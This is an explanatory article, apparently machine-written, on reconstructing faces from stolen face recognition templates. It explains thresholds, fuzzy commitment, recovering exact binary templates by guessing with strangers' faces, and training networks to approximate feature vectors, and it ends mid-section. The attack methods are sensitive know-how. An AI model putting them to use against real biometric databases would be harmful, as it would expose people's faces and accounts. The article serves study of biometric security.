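# Reconstructing face images from stolen face recognition templates

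## What a face recognition system stores and what a thief obtains

Face recognition systems automatically recognise people from images of their faces. People use them to unlock phones, and banks and border agencies use them to control access. To recognise someone later, a system must store information about their face. Most systems store a template instead of the person's photograph. A template is a list of numbers that software computes from the photograph.

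Technology companies have presented this as a safeguard. Tangari, Keskar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Inversion of Deep Biometric Representations*, quote Apple's assurance that nobody can reverse engineer a fingerprint image from the data behind its Touch ID sensor. They also quote Microsoft's claim that an attacker who took biometric data from a Windows device could not turn it back into a sample a sensor would recognise.

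*Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2020) describes an attack that produces a picture of a face from a cryptographically protected template. The attacker recovers a string of bits that the protection was supposed to hide, estimates the list of numbers from which the system derived those bits, and turns the numbers into an image. Other researchers have since found better ways to make the image. How much of a face a thief can recover depends first on what the system stored.

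### One face, from enrolment to login

When an employee enrols in a system that logs people in by face, a camera takes her picture and a neural network, called the feature extractor, turns it into a fixed-length list of real numbers, called a feature vector or embedding. FaceNet, the main extractor in Keller and colleagues' experiments, produces 128 numbers, and LightCNN, which they also tested, produces 256. Training adjusts the network until photographs of one person give vectors that are close together and photographs of different people give vectors that are far apart, without anyone deciding in advance what each number should mean.

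The server stores the vector under her user name. When she next logs in, the camera takes a new picture, the extractor computes a new vector, and the server fetches the stored one and compares the two. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) describes the same routine and points out that the login picture and its vector exist only briefly. The enrolled vector stays in the database as long as the account exists.

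The two vectors never match exactly, because the light, her pose and her expression have changed overnight. So the system measures how similar they are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two vectors point:

cosine similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

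In an example with only three numbers per vector, the stored vector is (1, 2, 2) and the vector from this morning's picture is (2, 1, 2). Each has length √9 = 3. Multiplying them place by place and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or about 0.89. If a stranger tries her account with a picture that gives (2, 2, −1), also of length 3, the sum is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 and the similarity is 4 ÷ 9, or about 0.44.

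Some systems measure straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead. For vectors of length 1, both measures rank matches in the same order, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

### Thresholds and the two error rates

Whether a similarity of 0.44 is enough to admit the stranger depends on the threshold, the lowest similarity that the system accepts. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives two real thresholds for a FaceNet system, 0.51 for strict use and 0.38 for looser use. With these thresholds, the toy system would reject the stranger under strict use but accept them under looser use. It would accept the employee, at 0.89, under both.

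Operators choose a threshold by the errors it produces. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system accepts. The true acceptance rate (TAR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it accepts. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Setting a strict threshold takes many comparisons. Keller and colleagues used BLUFR, a benchmark built on LFW, a public collection of 13,233 face photographs. Each of BLUFR's ten sessions has about 157,000 comparisons between pictures of the same person and about 47 million between pictures of different people. The threshold for a FAR of 0.1% is the score that roughly 47,000 of the different-person pairs reach. The TAR is the share of same-person pairs that reach that threshold.

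With ordinary FaceNet vectors, Keller and colleagues' system accepted a second real photograph of the right person 99.11% of the time at a FAR of 1%, and 97.34% of the time at 0.1%. Many protection schemes require binary input, so the system can also convert each vector to a binary template of 128 zeros and ones. With these templates, it accepted the right person 95.44% of the time at a FAR of 1% and 85.94% of the time at 0.1%, where it rejected about one genuine attempt in seven.

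The FAR is also the baseline for judging an attack. At a FAR of 0.1%, an average of one stranger in a thousand gets into a given account by chance. If a system accepted reconstructed faces at the same rate, the reconstructions would contain nothing useful about the victims.

### Why not just encrypt it?

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. This works because a user types exactly the same password every time. A face never produces exactly the same vector twice, and a good hash or cipher turns a tiny change in the input into a completely different output, so two scrambled vectors of the same person would look unrelated.

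The system could encrypt the vector and decrypt it for each comparison, but it must also store the key. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a thief who takes everything in permanent storage takes the key as well. Mai and colleagues add that an attacker could also intercept the decrypted template during a login attempt. Some manufacturers keep the template and key inside a dedicated chip, such as the Secure Enclave in iPhones, but this helps only on devices that have one. In 2017, Mai and colleagues believed that almost all face recognition vendors stored templates without template protection, though this was an impression rather than a survey and may not reflect current practice.

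Template protection is meant to do for faces what hashing does for passwords. It transforms the template so that a thief should learn nothing from it, while the system can still recognise a slightly different picture of the same face. Fuzzy commitment, which Keller and colleagues attacked, is one of several such schemes.

The yardstick for such schemes is ISO/IEC 24745, a standard from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). It defines three properties:

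- **Irreversibility:** nobody can use the protected template to determine any information about the biometric data behind it.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can connect two templates with each other, or with the person they came from.
- **Renewability:** the operator can make many unlinkable templates from the same person's samples, each good enough to recognise that person and none revealing the original.

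The words "any information" make irreversibility a very strict requirement. A blurry reconstruction that reveals someone's sex and rough age would violate this requirement, even if it could never open the account.

An unprotected feature vector cannot meet the other two requirements. If two companies use the same extractor, their vectors for a shared customer will be close together, and a single cosine similarity is enough to link the records. Enrolling the customer again after a leak gives a vector close to the stolen one, because the network was trained to produce similar vectors for the same face.

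A person whose face template is stolen cannot change her face. ISO/IEC contrast this with a stolen password or token, which can be replaced. Someone whose fingerprint is stolen can enrol another finger, and someone whose iris scan is stolen can enrol the other eye, but a person has only one face. A good protection scheme would let the operator cancel the stolen template and issue a new one, but this would not help if the thief had already reconstructed the face from the old one.

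### What has actually leaked

Researchers often cite the leak from BioStar 2, a building-access platform from the security manufacturer Suprema. In August 2019, two researchers working with vpnMentor, a commercial site that reviews VPN services, found the platform's database open to the internet. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) counts 27.8 million accessible records, including more than a million fingerprint records, and lists "facial recognition information and images of users". The Belgian Data Protection Authority took up the case after the staffing agency Adecco Belgium reported it. According to the law firm Hunton, the compromised data included fingerprints and images allowing facial recognition. Suprema's president admitted the access but said that it affected far fewer users than people were speculating and that the investigation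 had so far found no sign of downloading (Perala, 2019).

BioStar 2 exposed photographs. It is unclear whether it also exposed face templates, since "facial recognition information" could mean feature vectors or something else. Tangari and colleagues cite the case as a breach of biometric templates, but the finders' description does not establish that these included face templates.

In August 2026, ClarityCheck, a reverse image search and identity verification service, left exposed a 450-gigabyte database containing more than nine million user images, according to TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*.

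Neither case is a confirmed theft of face feature vectors, the kind of theft that reconstruction research assumes. The assumption is reasonable because databases leak often, but a thief who already has the photographs doesn't need to reconstruct the faces.

Some in the industry make a similar argument. *The fallacy of hacked face biometrics' vulnerability*, a July 2024 opinion piece in Biometric Update, argues that stolen templates are no greater a risk than the pictures people post on social media. That is hard to dispute for a named person with a public profile. Keller and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows who the users are can collect their photographs online, and that no template protection will prevent it. The argument is much weaker for a database that holds account numbers and vectors but no names, or for people who keep their pictures off the internet. In those cases,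 a reconstruction may be the thief's only way to link a face to the record.

### What the research lets the attacker have

In most of the research, therefore, the attacker has the stolen records but has no photographs of the victims and doesn't know who they are. Prabhakar and colleagues compare the theft to a smash-and-grab raid: the thief gets everything the system keeps permanently, including any helper data. Helper data is information that a protection scheme stores unprotected so that it can recognise a new, slightly different picture of the same person.

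The attacker also has a public collection of unrelated faces and some access to the feature extractor. By running these faces through the extractor, the attacker gets pairs of pictures and vectors. With enough pairs, the attacker can train a neural network to reconstruct a picture from a vector.

Access to the extractor comes in two grades:

- With **black-box access** the attacker can submit images and see the resulting vectors, and nothing more. Mai and colleagues assume this, on the grounds that an attacker could buy the vendor's software kit.
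- With **white-box access** the attacker also knows the inside of the network, and can calculate how a small change to any pixel would move the vector.

Keller and colleagues assume white-box access, including to the procedure that turns vectors into bits. They justify this by arguing that anyone can download an academic system or buy a commercial one. That seems fair for products on open sale, but less so for a system that a company built in-house and never sold. Prabhakar and colleagues assume black-box access, though their attacker's queries return templates in protected form. Tangari and colleagues assume no access, so their attacker has to guess from the stolen vector which extractor produced it.

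Mai and colleagues simplify the attacker's task by letting the reconstructed image go straight into the feature extractor, as though a camera had captured it. A real intruder may have to hold a printed photograph or a mask up to a sensor, and many systems check for signs of a live person. How much this matters depends on the device. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph fooled the face unlock on a large share of phones on sale. Mai and colleagues are stricter in other respects, since their attacker gets fewer than five or so attempts per victim and learns only whether each one succeeded, not the similarity score.

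### Four ways to test a reconstruction

Keller and colleagues considered asking people to judge the quality of reconstructed faces, but rejected the idea because human judgements are inconsistent. They used recognition systems instead, counting a reconstruction as successful if a system accepted it as the victim.

The answer then depends on which picture the system enrolled and which extractor it runs. Keller and colleagues took over four tests from a survey of biometric reconstruction by Gomez-Barrero and Galbally:

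| | Same feature extractor | Different feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| **Same image:** the system enrolled the photograph behind the stolen template | SISFE: the thief returns to the breached system, or to another running the same product with the same photograph | SIDFE: the victim gave the same photograph to a system running a different product |
| **Different image:** the system enrolled another photograph of the same person | DISFE: the victim has another account on the same product, opened with a new photograph | DIDFE: both the product and the photograph are new |

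Mai and colleagues use only the left-hand column, and call its two tests Type I and Type II.

The same-image test with the same extractor is the easiest, and it can overstate how good a reconstruction is. A feature vector records some details specific to the photograph it came from, such as the angle of the head, the lighting or a hairstyle the person no longer has. Reproducing these details raises a reconstruction's score against the original photograph but doesn't help it match another one. Matching a different photograph is hard in LFW because pictures of the same person can differ in age, pose and lighting.

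Changing the extractor also makes the test harder. The attacker built the reconstruction to produce the right numbers in one particular network, and it may do so through quirks of that network that have little to do with how the person looks. A different extractor does not share all of those quirks. To pass with both a new photograph and a new extractor, the reconstruction has to contain the features that any competent system would extract from any picture of that person, which is why Keller and colleagues treat DIDFE as the most general of the four tests.

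Face recognition systems sometimes reject genuine photographs of the right person, so they would sometimes reject even a perfect reconstruction. At a FAR of 0.1%, LightCNN accepted a second genuine photograph of the right person in 95.66% of comparisons, and Dlib, a third extractor, in 92.23%. When Keller and colleagues reduced the Dlib vectors to bits, Dlib's acceptance rate fell to 20.21%. This last system rejects about 80% of genuine photographs, so a reconstruction that fails against it may still be a good one.

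## Step one: recovering the binary template behind a fuzzy commitment

Fuzzy commitment works on strings of bits, but a feature extractor produces real numbers. The system therefore converts each feature vector to a binary template, then hides the template with a random string. Keller and colleagues' published attack recovers the binary template exactly from this hidden version by trying other people's faces until one matches.

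### Turning a feature vector into bits

Keller and colleagues converted vectors by random projection, a simple method that they say more than 400 constructions use. The operator fills a square table W with random numbers and keeps it. The binary template b of a feature vector v is then

b = (sign(Wᵀv) + 1) ÷ 2

Each column of W is a random direction. The product Wᵀv contains the dot product of v with each column. The sign function replaces each positive result with +1 and each negative result with −1. Adding 1 and halving turns these into 1 and 0. A vector of 128 numbers gives a template of 128 bits.

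The employee from the earlier example had the stored vector (1, 2, 2). Suppose the columns of W are (1, −1, 1), (2, 1, −3) and (−1, 2, 1). Her dot products are 1, −2 and 5, so her binary template is 101. Her vector from this morning, (2, 1, 2), gives 3, −1 and 2, so its template is also 101. The stranger's vector, (2, 2, −1), gives −1, 9 and 1, so the stranger's template is 011, which differs from hers in two of the three places.

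Each bit records which side of a random plane a vector lies on. The probability that a random plane separates two vectors is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.89 are about 27 degrees apart, so about 15% of their bits should differ, or 19 bits in 128. Vectors at right angles should differ in half their bits, which is roughly what Keller and colleagues expect for two different people. The system can therefore count differing bits (the Hamming distance) instead of computing a cosine similarity.

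An operator could keep W secret or give each user a different one. Keller and colleagues assume their white-box attacker has W in either case. A separate W for each user doesn't lower their attack's success rate, because the attacker can convert the same collection of faces again with each user's W. But if the thief could not obtain W, it would work like a secret key, which the operator would have to store safely.

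### Hiding the bits behind a codeword

Juels and Wattenberg (1999), in *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme*, proposed using a hash function and an error-correcting code to store such a template so that a slightly different one would still unlock it.

An error-correcting code is a set of strings, called codewords, that differ in enough bits for a receiver to recognise one even after a few of its bits have flipped. The paper's smallest example has two codewords, 000 and 111, and the decoder takes a majority vote, so it reads 101 as 111. Putting two such blocks side by side gives a six-bit code with four codewords: 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. The decoder can repair one wrong bit in each block.

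Suppose that the employee's binary template is b = 110001. At enrolment the system does the following:

1. It picks a codeword at random, say c = 111000.
2. It computes the helper data z = b XOR c. XOR compares two strings place by place and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, so z = 001001.
3. It stores z and a hash of c, and deletes both b and c.

The next morning her new picture gives 100001, which has one wrong bit. The system computes 100001 XOR 001001 = 101000. This is the codeword 111000 with the same bit wrong, and the majority vote corrects it. The system hashes the result, finds that it matches the stored hash, and lets her in. A picture with too many wrong bits would decode to another codeword, which has a completely different hash.

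The scheme avoids the problem with hashing faces directly because it hashes the codeword, which is identical at every successful login. The error-correcting code handles the noise.

### What the security claim assumes

Anyone who sees the helper data z = 001001 can combine it with each of the four codewords and conclude that b must be 001001, 001110, 110001 or 110110. That rules out 60 of the 64 possible six-bit strings. If b was random, the remaining four are equally likely, and only checking them against the hash can show which is right.

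A thief could hash every codeword if there were only four, so a real system needs far more. Juels and Wattenberg recommended about 2⁸⁰, which would require an attacker to compute 2⁷⁹ hashes on average. Using more codewords of the same length lowers the tolerance for errors, because the codewords must be closer together. For a fingerprint reader, Juels and Wattenberg found a 511-bit code with 2⁷⁶ codewords that could correct 85 wrong bits, or almost 17%.

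They also proved that anyone who could find c from the stored record could invert the hash function on a random codeword, which should be infeasible. The proof assumes that the template is uniformly random, so that every string of bits is equally likely. They warned in the same paper that the theorem does not hold for other distributions. A slight bias would do little damage, but a good analysis would need detailed knowledge of how real templates are distributed. They listed as an open problem whether any common biometric came close to uniform.

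Face templates fall far short of this. In the toy system, suppose that the first and fourth bits of real people's templates almost always differed. Two of the four candidates, 001001 and 110110, would then be very unlikely, leaving the thief with two likely ones, 001110 and 110001. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the same kind of leak in later schemes that add a random codeword to a face vector without first converting it to bits. When the input is real faces, the helper data reveals part of what it should hide.

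The network's training also makes templates easier to guess. An extractor has to ignore lighting, pose and expression, and Keller and colleagues argue that most biometric systems lose entropy to gain this reliability. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits, so a secret with 10 bits of entropy is about as hard to guess as ten coin tosses. Researchers had hoped that deep networks, because they are so accurate, would be reliable without losing much entropy.

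An attacker needs only a value similar to the template, because the scheme will correct the rest, as Fuller, Reyzin and Smith point out in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?* Their measure, fuzzy min-entropy, therefore suits this problem better than ordinary entropy. It is based on the probability that an attacker's best single guess falls within the tolerated distance of the template. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the fuzzy min-entropy is 10 bits, however long the template is.

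### Guessing with strangers' faces

The attacker computes a binary template from each face in the public collection of unrelated faces. For a stolen record, the attacker tries these templates one at a time, repeating the server's login check: XOR the template with z, decode the result, hash it, and compare the hash with the stored one. If the hashes match, the server would have accepted that stranger's face for the account.

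Hidano, Ohki and Takahashi had already studied such guessing in *Evaluation of security for biometric guessing attacks in biometric cryptosystem* (2012), and Keller and colleagues adapted that paper's attack on a fingerprint system to faces. In the journal version of their work, *Inverting Binarizations of Facial Templates Produced by Deep Learning (and Its Implications)* (2021), Keller and colleagues call this stage a variant of a known attack. They present the next stage, which turns the bits back into an approximate feature vector, as the new contribution.

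All of this happens on the attacker's own computer, so the server receives no login attempts and cannot lock the account after five failures. The attacker doesn't present anything to a camera, so checks for a live person do not apply either. Prabhakar and colleagues compare the attacker's public face collection to the lists of real passwords from earlier breaches that password crackers use.

Unlike in password cracking, where a close guess reveals nothing, a close guess here is enough to reveal the whole template. The table shows what happens when three faces are tried in the toy system, where the victim's template is 110001 and z is 001001.

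| | The employee returns | A stranger who fits | A stranger who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template of the new picture | 100 001 | 111 101 | 011 010 |
| After XOR with z | 101 000 | 110 100 | 010 011 |
| Codeword after decoding | 111 000 | 111 000 | 000 111 |
| Does its hash match? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Codeword XOR z | 110 001 | **110 001** | 001 110 |

The accepted stranger's template, 111101, differs from the victim's in two places. The decoder removes these differences as noise, leaving the victim's codeword c. Since the system made z by combining b with c, combining z with c gives back b. The attacker now has 110001, exactly as the system computed it at enrolment. One accepted face is enough, because every accepted face leads to the same b unless two codewords have the same hash, which a good hash function makes negligibly rare.

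In many other systems, a stranger's face that is accepted reveals much less about the victim's template. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) describes an attack on systems that keep the template encrypted and reveal only whether a login succeeded. Finding one accepted face takes 1 ÷ FAR attempts on average, or 1,000 at a FAR of 0.1%. The attacker then knows only that the victim's vector is near the accepted one, and must submit many more queries to locate it. Fuzzy commitment makes these extra queries unnecessary, because the stored helper data contains the exact offset.

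Exact recovery also undermines renewability. After a breach, the operator can pick a new codeword and issue the employee a new record. But if the system keeps the same extractor and W, the recovered template should open the new record about as reliably as a genuine photograph of her would.

The attacker needs both z and the hash. Keller and colleagues note that systems usually keep z on a token the user carries and only the hash on the server. A thief who copied such a server's database would have no z to combine with the guesses. The attack works if the operator also stores z on the server, as some do for convenience, or if the thief also gets the token. The researchers assume the attacker has z because the scheme treats helper data as public. They add that an attacker who could see whether a login had succeeded would not need the stored hash, but would have to submit the guesses to the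 live system, where login limits apply.

### How many accounts opened

To test the attack, Keller and colleagues built a system with 300 users, chosen from the 1,680 people in LFW with at least two photographs. The other 5,449 people in the collection supplied the guesses, one picture each. The researchers set the tolerance for wrong bits at the level that gives a FAR of 0.1%. With FaceNet as the extractor, the guesses opened 289 of the 300 accounts. The researchers then repeated the test with two other extractors, and also ran each test on the original feature vectors, without converting them to bits:

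| Accounts opened | FaceNet | LightCNN | Dlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the system compares bits | 96.3% | 96.0% | 75.0% |
| When it compares the original vectors | 86.0% | 85.3% | 87.3% |

A FAR of 0.1% is strict against someone at a door with one attempt, and high accuracy at that level counts as excellent on face recognition benchmarks. But a thief with 5,449 faces and unlimited attempts can expect more than five of them to match an average account.

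A slower hash function would not help much. Websites use deliberately slow hashes to protect weak passwords, which works well when an attacker needs billions of guesses. Here, even if each hash took a full second, trying all 5,449 faces would take only about an hour and a half per account.

The Dlib system also rejects most genuine photographs, which makes it unusable in practice, so its lower figure is not evidence of a safer design.

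In the experiment, the users, the guesses and the comparisons that fixed the threshold all came from the same collection, which probably favours the attacker. Keller and colleagues write that any public set of faces would do. That is plausible, but a thief whose collection differed from the system's users in age or ethnicity might well need more guesses.

### Why some faces are easier to guess

If every user were equally easy to guess, each stranger would have a 0.1% chance of opening any given account, and the chance that at least one of the 5,449 succeeded would be

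1 − 0.999⁵⁴⁴⁹ ≈ 99.6%

Only one or two of the 300 accounts should have stayed shut. With FaceNet, 11 did, and with Dlib 75 did.

Keller and colleagues found that the share of successful guesses across all users was close to the FAR, but the successes were unevenly spread. Many strangers opened some accounts, while few or none opened others. The researchers compare the easy targets to people with common passwords.

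An attacker opens fewer accounts in total when the risk is uneven across users. Suppose that half the users have a face that 0.19% of strangers match, and the other half a face that only 0.01% match, so the average is still 0.1%. After 5,449 guesses, the attacker has opened practically every account in the easy half but only about 42% of those in the hard half. That is about 71% of all accounts, compared with 99.6% if all users had the same risk. Most of the successful guesses matched accounts that earlier guesses had already opened.

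Because of this unevenness, a user with an unusual face may be much safer than the FAR suggests, while an attacker can recover the template of a user with a common face after a few hundred guesses. If an operator publishes only an average error rate, neither user can judge their own risk well.

Modern extractors have not removed this unevenness. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of faces that together match as many people as possible. Their attacker has stolen nothing and gets between 5 and 30 login attempts. Several earlier studies had concluded that such "master faces" did no better than ordinary strangers' faces against up-to-date systems. Paik and colleagues found that they did up to 9.5 times better than predicted by the FAR, which is the success rate of a stranger picked at random. Their tests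 included systems built on Amazon's commercial service, where the result held provided that the attacker could buy access to the same service.

### Is binarisation to blame?

The weakness may lie in the conversion to bits rather than in fuzzy commitment itself. Random projection is crude, since dot products of 0.01 and 50 both become a 1. The guesses might fail against a conversion that preserves more of what distinguishes one face from another.

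To answer this, Keller and colleagues ran the tests on the original feature vectors, which simulates a binarisation that loses no information. A guess counted as a success if its cosine similarity to the victim's vector reached the threshold for a FAR of 0.1%. The guesses still opened between 85% and 87% of accounts with all three extractors. The spread of risk between users also looked similar with and without binarisation.

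For FaceNet and LightCNN, a perfect conversion would have saved about one account in ten. That is an improvement, but no operator would accept a scheme that lost 85% of its templates. For Dlib, the guesses were more successful without binarisation.

The control can't show that binarisation is harmless, because the researchers chose both thresholds to give the same FAR. If a system accepts one stranger in a thousand, most of its accounts will accept at least one of 5,449 strangers, whatever the system stores. The result therefore shows that better binarisation can't prevent these attacks at that FAR. Binarisation still increases the other error rate, since the FaceNet system accepts fewer genuine photographs when it stores bits. An operator who loosened the threshold to accept more of them would raise the FAR and make guessing even easier.

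### How many bits of security a face can give

The false accept rate (FAR) limits the entropy of the templates. If a random stranger's face opens an account with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an attacker's best guess must succeed at least that often on average, so the fuzzy min-entropy of the templates cannot exceed log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Juels and Wattenberg had asked for about 80 bits. The limit is the same for a template of 128 bits or 10,000 bits if the system accepts strangers at that rate.

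Designers often report a much larger number, the effort of guessing the hidden secret blindly. Rathgeb, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Face Fuzzy Vault*, call this brute-force security and say that it usually overestimates the real level by a wide margin. They built a related scheme, a fuzzy vault, which hides a set of whole numbers derived from the face behind a secret polynomial. By brute force, breaking it would take effort measured in hundreds of bits. They judged it by how long an attacker with strangers' faces would need. The number of guesses that gives an even chance of success is

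log(0.5) ÷ log(1 − FAR)

At a FAR of 0.1% this is 693 guesses, and at 0.01% it is 6,931. Rathgeb and colleagues multiply the number of guesses by the computing steps each guess takes. With ArcFace, a newer extractor than FaceNet, they got an average of up to about 28 bits, or some 270 million steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Part of the estimate is extrapolation, because no stranger in their data matched at the strictest settings.

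Stricter settings increase security but reject more genuine users. On the harder of their two test collections, Rathgeb and colleagues estimated 23.3 bits of security at a setting that accepted 99.5% of genuine attempts. Tightening it until the system accepted only 55% raised the estimate to 25.9 bits. They observed that the few pairs of different people who still matched were probably siblings or identical twins.

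A face system with 80 bits of security would need a FAR below 1 in 10²⁴. There are only about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of living people, so a system with that error rate would not be expected to confuse any two people on Earth, including twins. No test could confirm such a low rate, and nothing in the published results suggests that any extractor comes near it.

Some designers still rely on the entropy of faces for security. *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026) describes a scheme that hashes many short pieces of a bit string derived from an ArcFace template of 1,024 numbers. Its security argument assumes that biometric data has high entropy. The designers tested this with standard entropy estimates, which were high for the hashed pieces. But these estimates measure how unpredictable the strings are, and the attack on fuzzy commitment only required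 finding one stranger whom the system would accept. Against any scheme, that kind of guessing succeeds at the rate at which the scheme accepts strangers.

Other researchers accept the limit and look for more entropy elsewhere. Fohr and Rathgeb (2025), in *Deep multi-biometric fuzzy commitment scheme*, assume that a single biometric has too little entropy and combine several. Murakami, Ohki and Takahashi (2016) applied fuzzy commitment to finger-vein scans, using data with six fingers per person. Rathgeb and colleagues cite fuzzy vaults that reached 65 bits with four fingerprints and 57 bits with two irises, though both rejected about 7% of genuine attempts. They suggest the same approach for faces, or adding a password.

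## Step two: approximating the feature vector from the binary template

The thief gets the victim's exact binary template by guessing with strangers' faces, but the networks that reconstruct faces need a feature vector of real numbers. So Keller and colleagues next estimate the vector v that produced the bits b.

In *Vulnerabilities in Binary Face Template*, Feng and Yuen (2012) described a general belief that binary face templates were secure because it was hard to reconstruct a face from one. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025), a proposal for checking faces on a smart card, still reflects this belief. It meets the irreversibility requirement by storing 64 or 128 signs on the card instead of the real numbers.

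### What the bits leave out

The employee's stored vector (1, 2, 2) gave dot products of 1, −2 and 5, and the system kept only their signs, as 101. The vector (−2, −1, 2) gives 1, −11 and 2, so its template is also 101, even though its cosine similarity to hers is 0. A thief cannot determine from the three bits which of the two vectors is hers.

The bits also contain no information about the vector's length, because doubling every number in the vector doubles the dot products without changing their signs. *The stochastic geometry of unconstrained one-bit data compression* (2018) notes that only the direction can be recovered from such measurements. This matters little to the thief, because cosine similarity does not depend on length.

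A two-dimensional example shows how closely a thief can estimate a vector's direction from its template. Suppose that each vector has two numbers and that the columns of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two bits are the signs of the two numbers. The template 11 means that both numbers are positive, so the vector's direction is between 0 and 90 degrees. A thief who guesses 45 degrees is wrong by at most 45 degrees, which corresponds to a similarity of at least 0.71.

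Real faces are spread unevenly across that quarter. Suppose the thief runs a public collection of faces through the extractor and finds that nearly all those with the template 11 lie between 60 and 80 degrees. With the same two bits as before, the thief can now guess 70 degrees and be wrong by at most 10 degrees for almost everyone, a similarity of at least 0.98.

In *Efficient Known-Sample Attack for Distance-Preserving Hashing Biometric Template Protection Schemes*, Lai, Jin and colleagues (2021) explain why such templates are usually trusted. If a template has fewer bits than the vector has numbers, finding the vector is like solving a system with fewer equations than unknowns. They accept that an attacker with no prior knowledge could do very little, but consider such an attacker unrealistic. They also point out that templates are useful for recognition only if similar faces give similar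 templates, and that this similarity leaks information.

Keller and colleagues' FaceNet system stores 128 bits for 128 numbers. Research on compressing vectors for search gives a rough idea of how well those bits preserve the vector's direction. According to *SAQ* (2025), if the planes are randomly oriented and at right angles to each other, the similarity between a vector and the centre of its region is nearly always about 0.8. Two arbitrary vectors from the same region would then typically have a similarity of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These figures were not measured on faces, and they would be lower if the columns of W were not at right angles.

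Clustering should help the thief in 128 dimensions too. In *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*, Plan and Vershynin (2011) proved that random planes cut a set of vectors into small regions if there are enough planes for the set's effective dimension. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary much. If face vectors vary in far fewer than 128 directions, 128 planes locate them more precisely than they would locate evenly spread vectors. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to calculate a figure for FaceNet.

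An operator could store fewer bits, so that more vectors share each template. *On the Risk of Cancelable Biometrics* (2019) warns that shorter templates may resist inversion better but make it easier for strangers to get in.

### Why a direct search fails

The obvious approach is to search for a vector whose bits agree with the stolen template:

v̂ = the x that minimises d(f(x), b)

Here f is the system's binarisation and d counts the bits that differ. Keller and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't work well.

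One difficulty is that f isn't differentiable. A typical search makes small changes to its guess and keeps going in whichever direction reduces the error. But changing the employee's vector from (1, 2, 2) to (1.1, 2, 2) only moves the dot products to 1.1, −1.8 and 4.9, and the template stays 101. A bit flips only when a dot product crosses zero, so almost every small change leaves the number of wrong bits the same and gives the search no direction to follow.

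The formula also has many solutions. Both (1, 2, 2) and (−2, −1, 2) have no wrong bits, so even a perfect search could return a vector perpendicular to the correct one.

The many solutions look like a more serious obstacle than the missing slope, because other researchers have worked around the latter. Each bit gives an inequality, since it records whether a certain dot product is positive. In *Security Analysis on Locality-Sensitive Hashing-based Biometric Template Protection Schemes*, Paik, Kim and Seo (2023) recovered vectors from several related schemes by treating the template as a list of such inequalities. According to their supplementary material, one of those schemes used the signs of 6,000 random projections. That many planes leave a much smaller region of solutions than 128 do, and any vector inside it is likely to be close to the original. With 128 planes, the attacker's choice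 of vector matters a great deal.

### Two networks trained together

Keller and colleagues trained two neural networks at the same time, F to turn a vector into bits and G to turn bits into a vector. For training data, they ran 35,000 photographs from VGG-Face, a public collection, through the target system's extractor and binarisation, producing a vector and its matching template for each photograph.

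G is the network the attacker wants. F is useful for training G, even though the attacker already knows the real binarisation and can compute it exactly, because F responds smoothly to small changes in its input. The training process can therefore use F to work out how a change in G's output would affect the bits.

Each network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is:

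L = L_pred + λ(L_cyc-ftr + L_cyc-bin)

L_pred is a prediction term, which is L_F when training F and L_G when training G. The other two are cycle-consistency terms, which measure how much a vector or template changes after passing through both networks and back to its original form. The parameter λ sets the weight of these two terms.

| Term | What it compares | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|---|
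| L_F | F(v) with the true bits b | F drifting away from the real binarisation, which would make it useless as a check on G |
| L_G | G(b) with the true vector v | G returning a vector that has the right bits but is far from the original |
| L_cyc-ftr | G(F(v)) with v | the two networks losing the face on the way from vector to bits and back |
| L_cyc-bin | F(G(b)) with b | G returning a plausible face vector that belongs to a different template |

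The comparisons between bits use binary cross-entropy, which scores each bit separately and penalises confident wrong answers more heavily. It replaces the count of differing bits, which has no slope. The comparisons between vectors use mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

L_G deals most directly with the problem of many solutions. When several answers are possible, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, so G learns to return roughly the average of the real face vectors that fit a template. In the two-dimensional example, that would be about 70 degrees rather than 45. Few if any of the 35,000 photographs would share all 128 bits, so in practice G has to generalise from similar templates.

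It is less clear how much the cycle terms contribute, because the 2020 paper reports no comparison with networks trained without them. In one of the round trips, F's outputs go to G without rounding during training. These outputs are close to 0 and 1 but not exactly 0 or 1, so they could carry slightly more information than a real template. Giving G real templates is a better check of how well it works.

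### Close enough to match

Keller and colleagues tested the trained network on almost 6,000 photographs that were not used in its training. Every recovered vector was similar enough to the original to pass the threshold for a FAR of 0.1%. Strangers' vectors would have passed it about six times in as many comparisons. With no failures in so many trials, the failure rate for similar photographs is probably below 0.05%.

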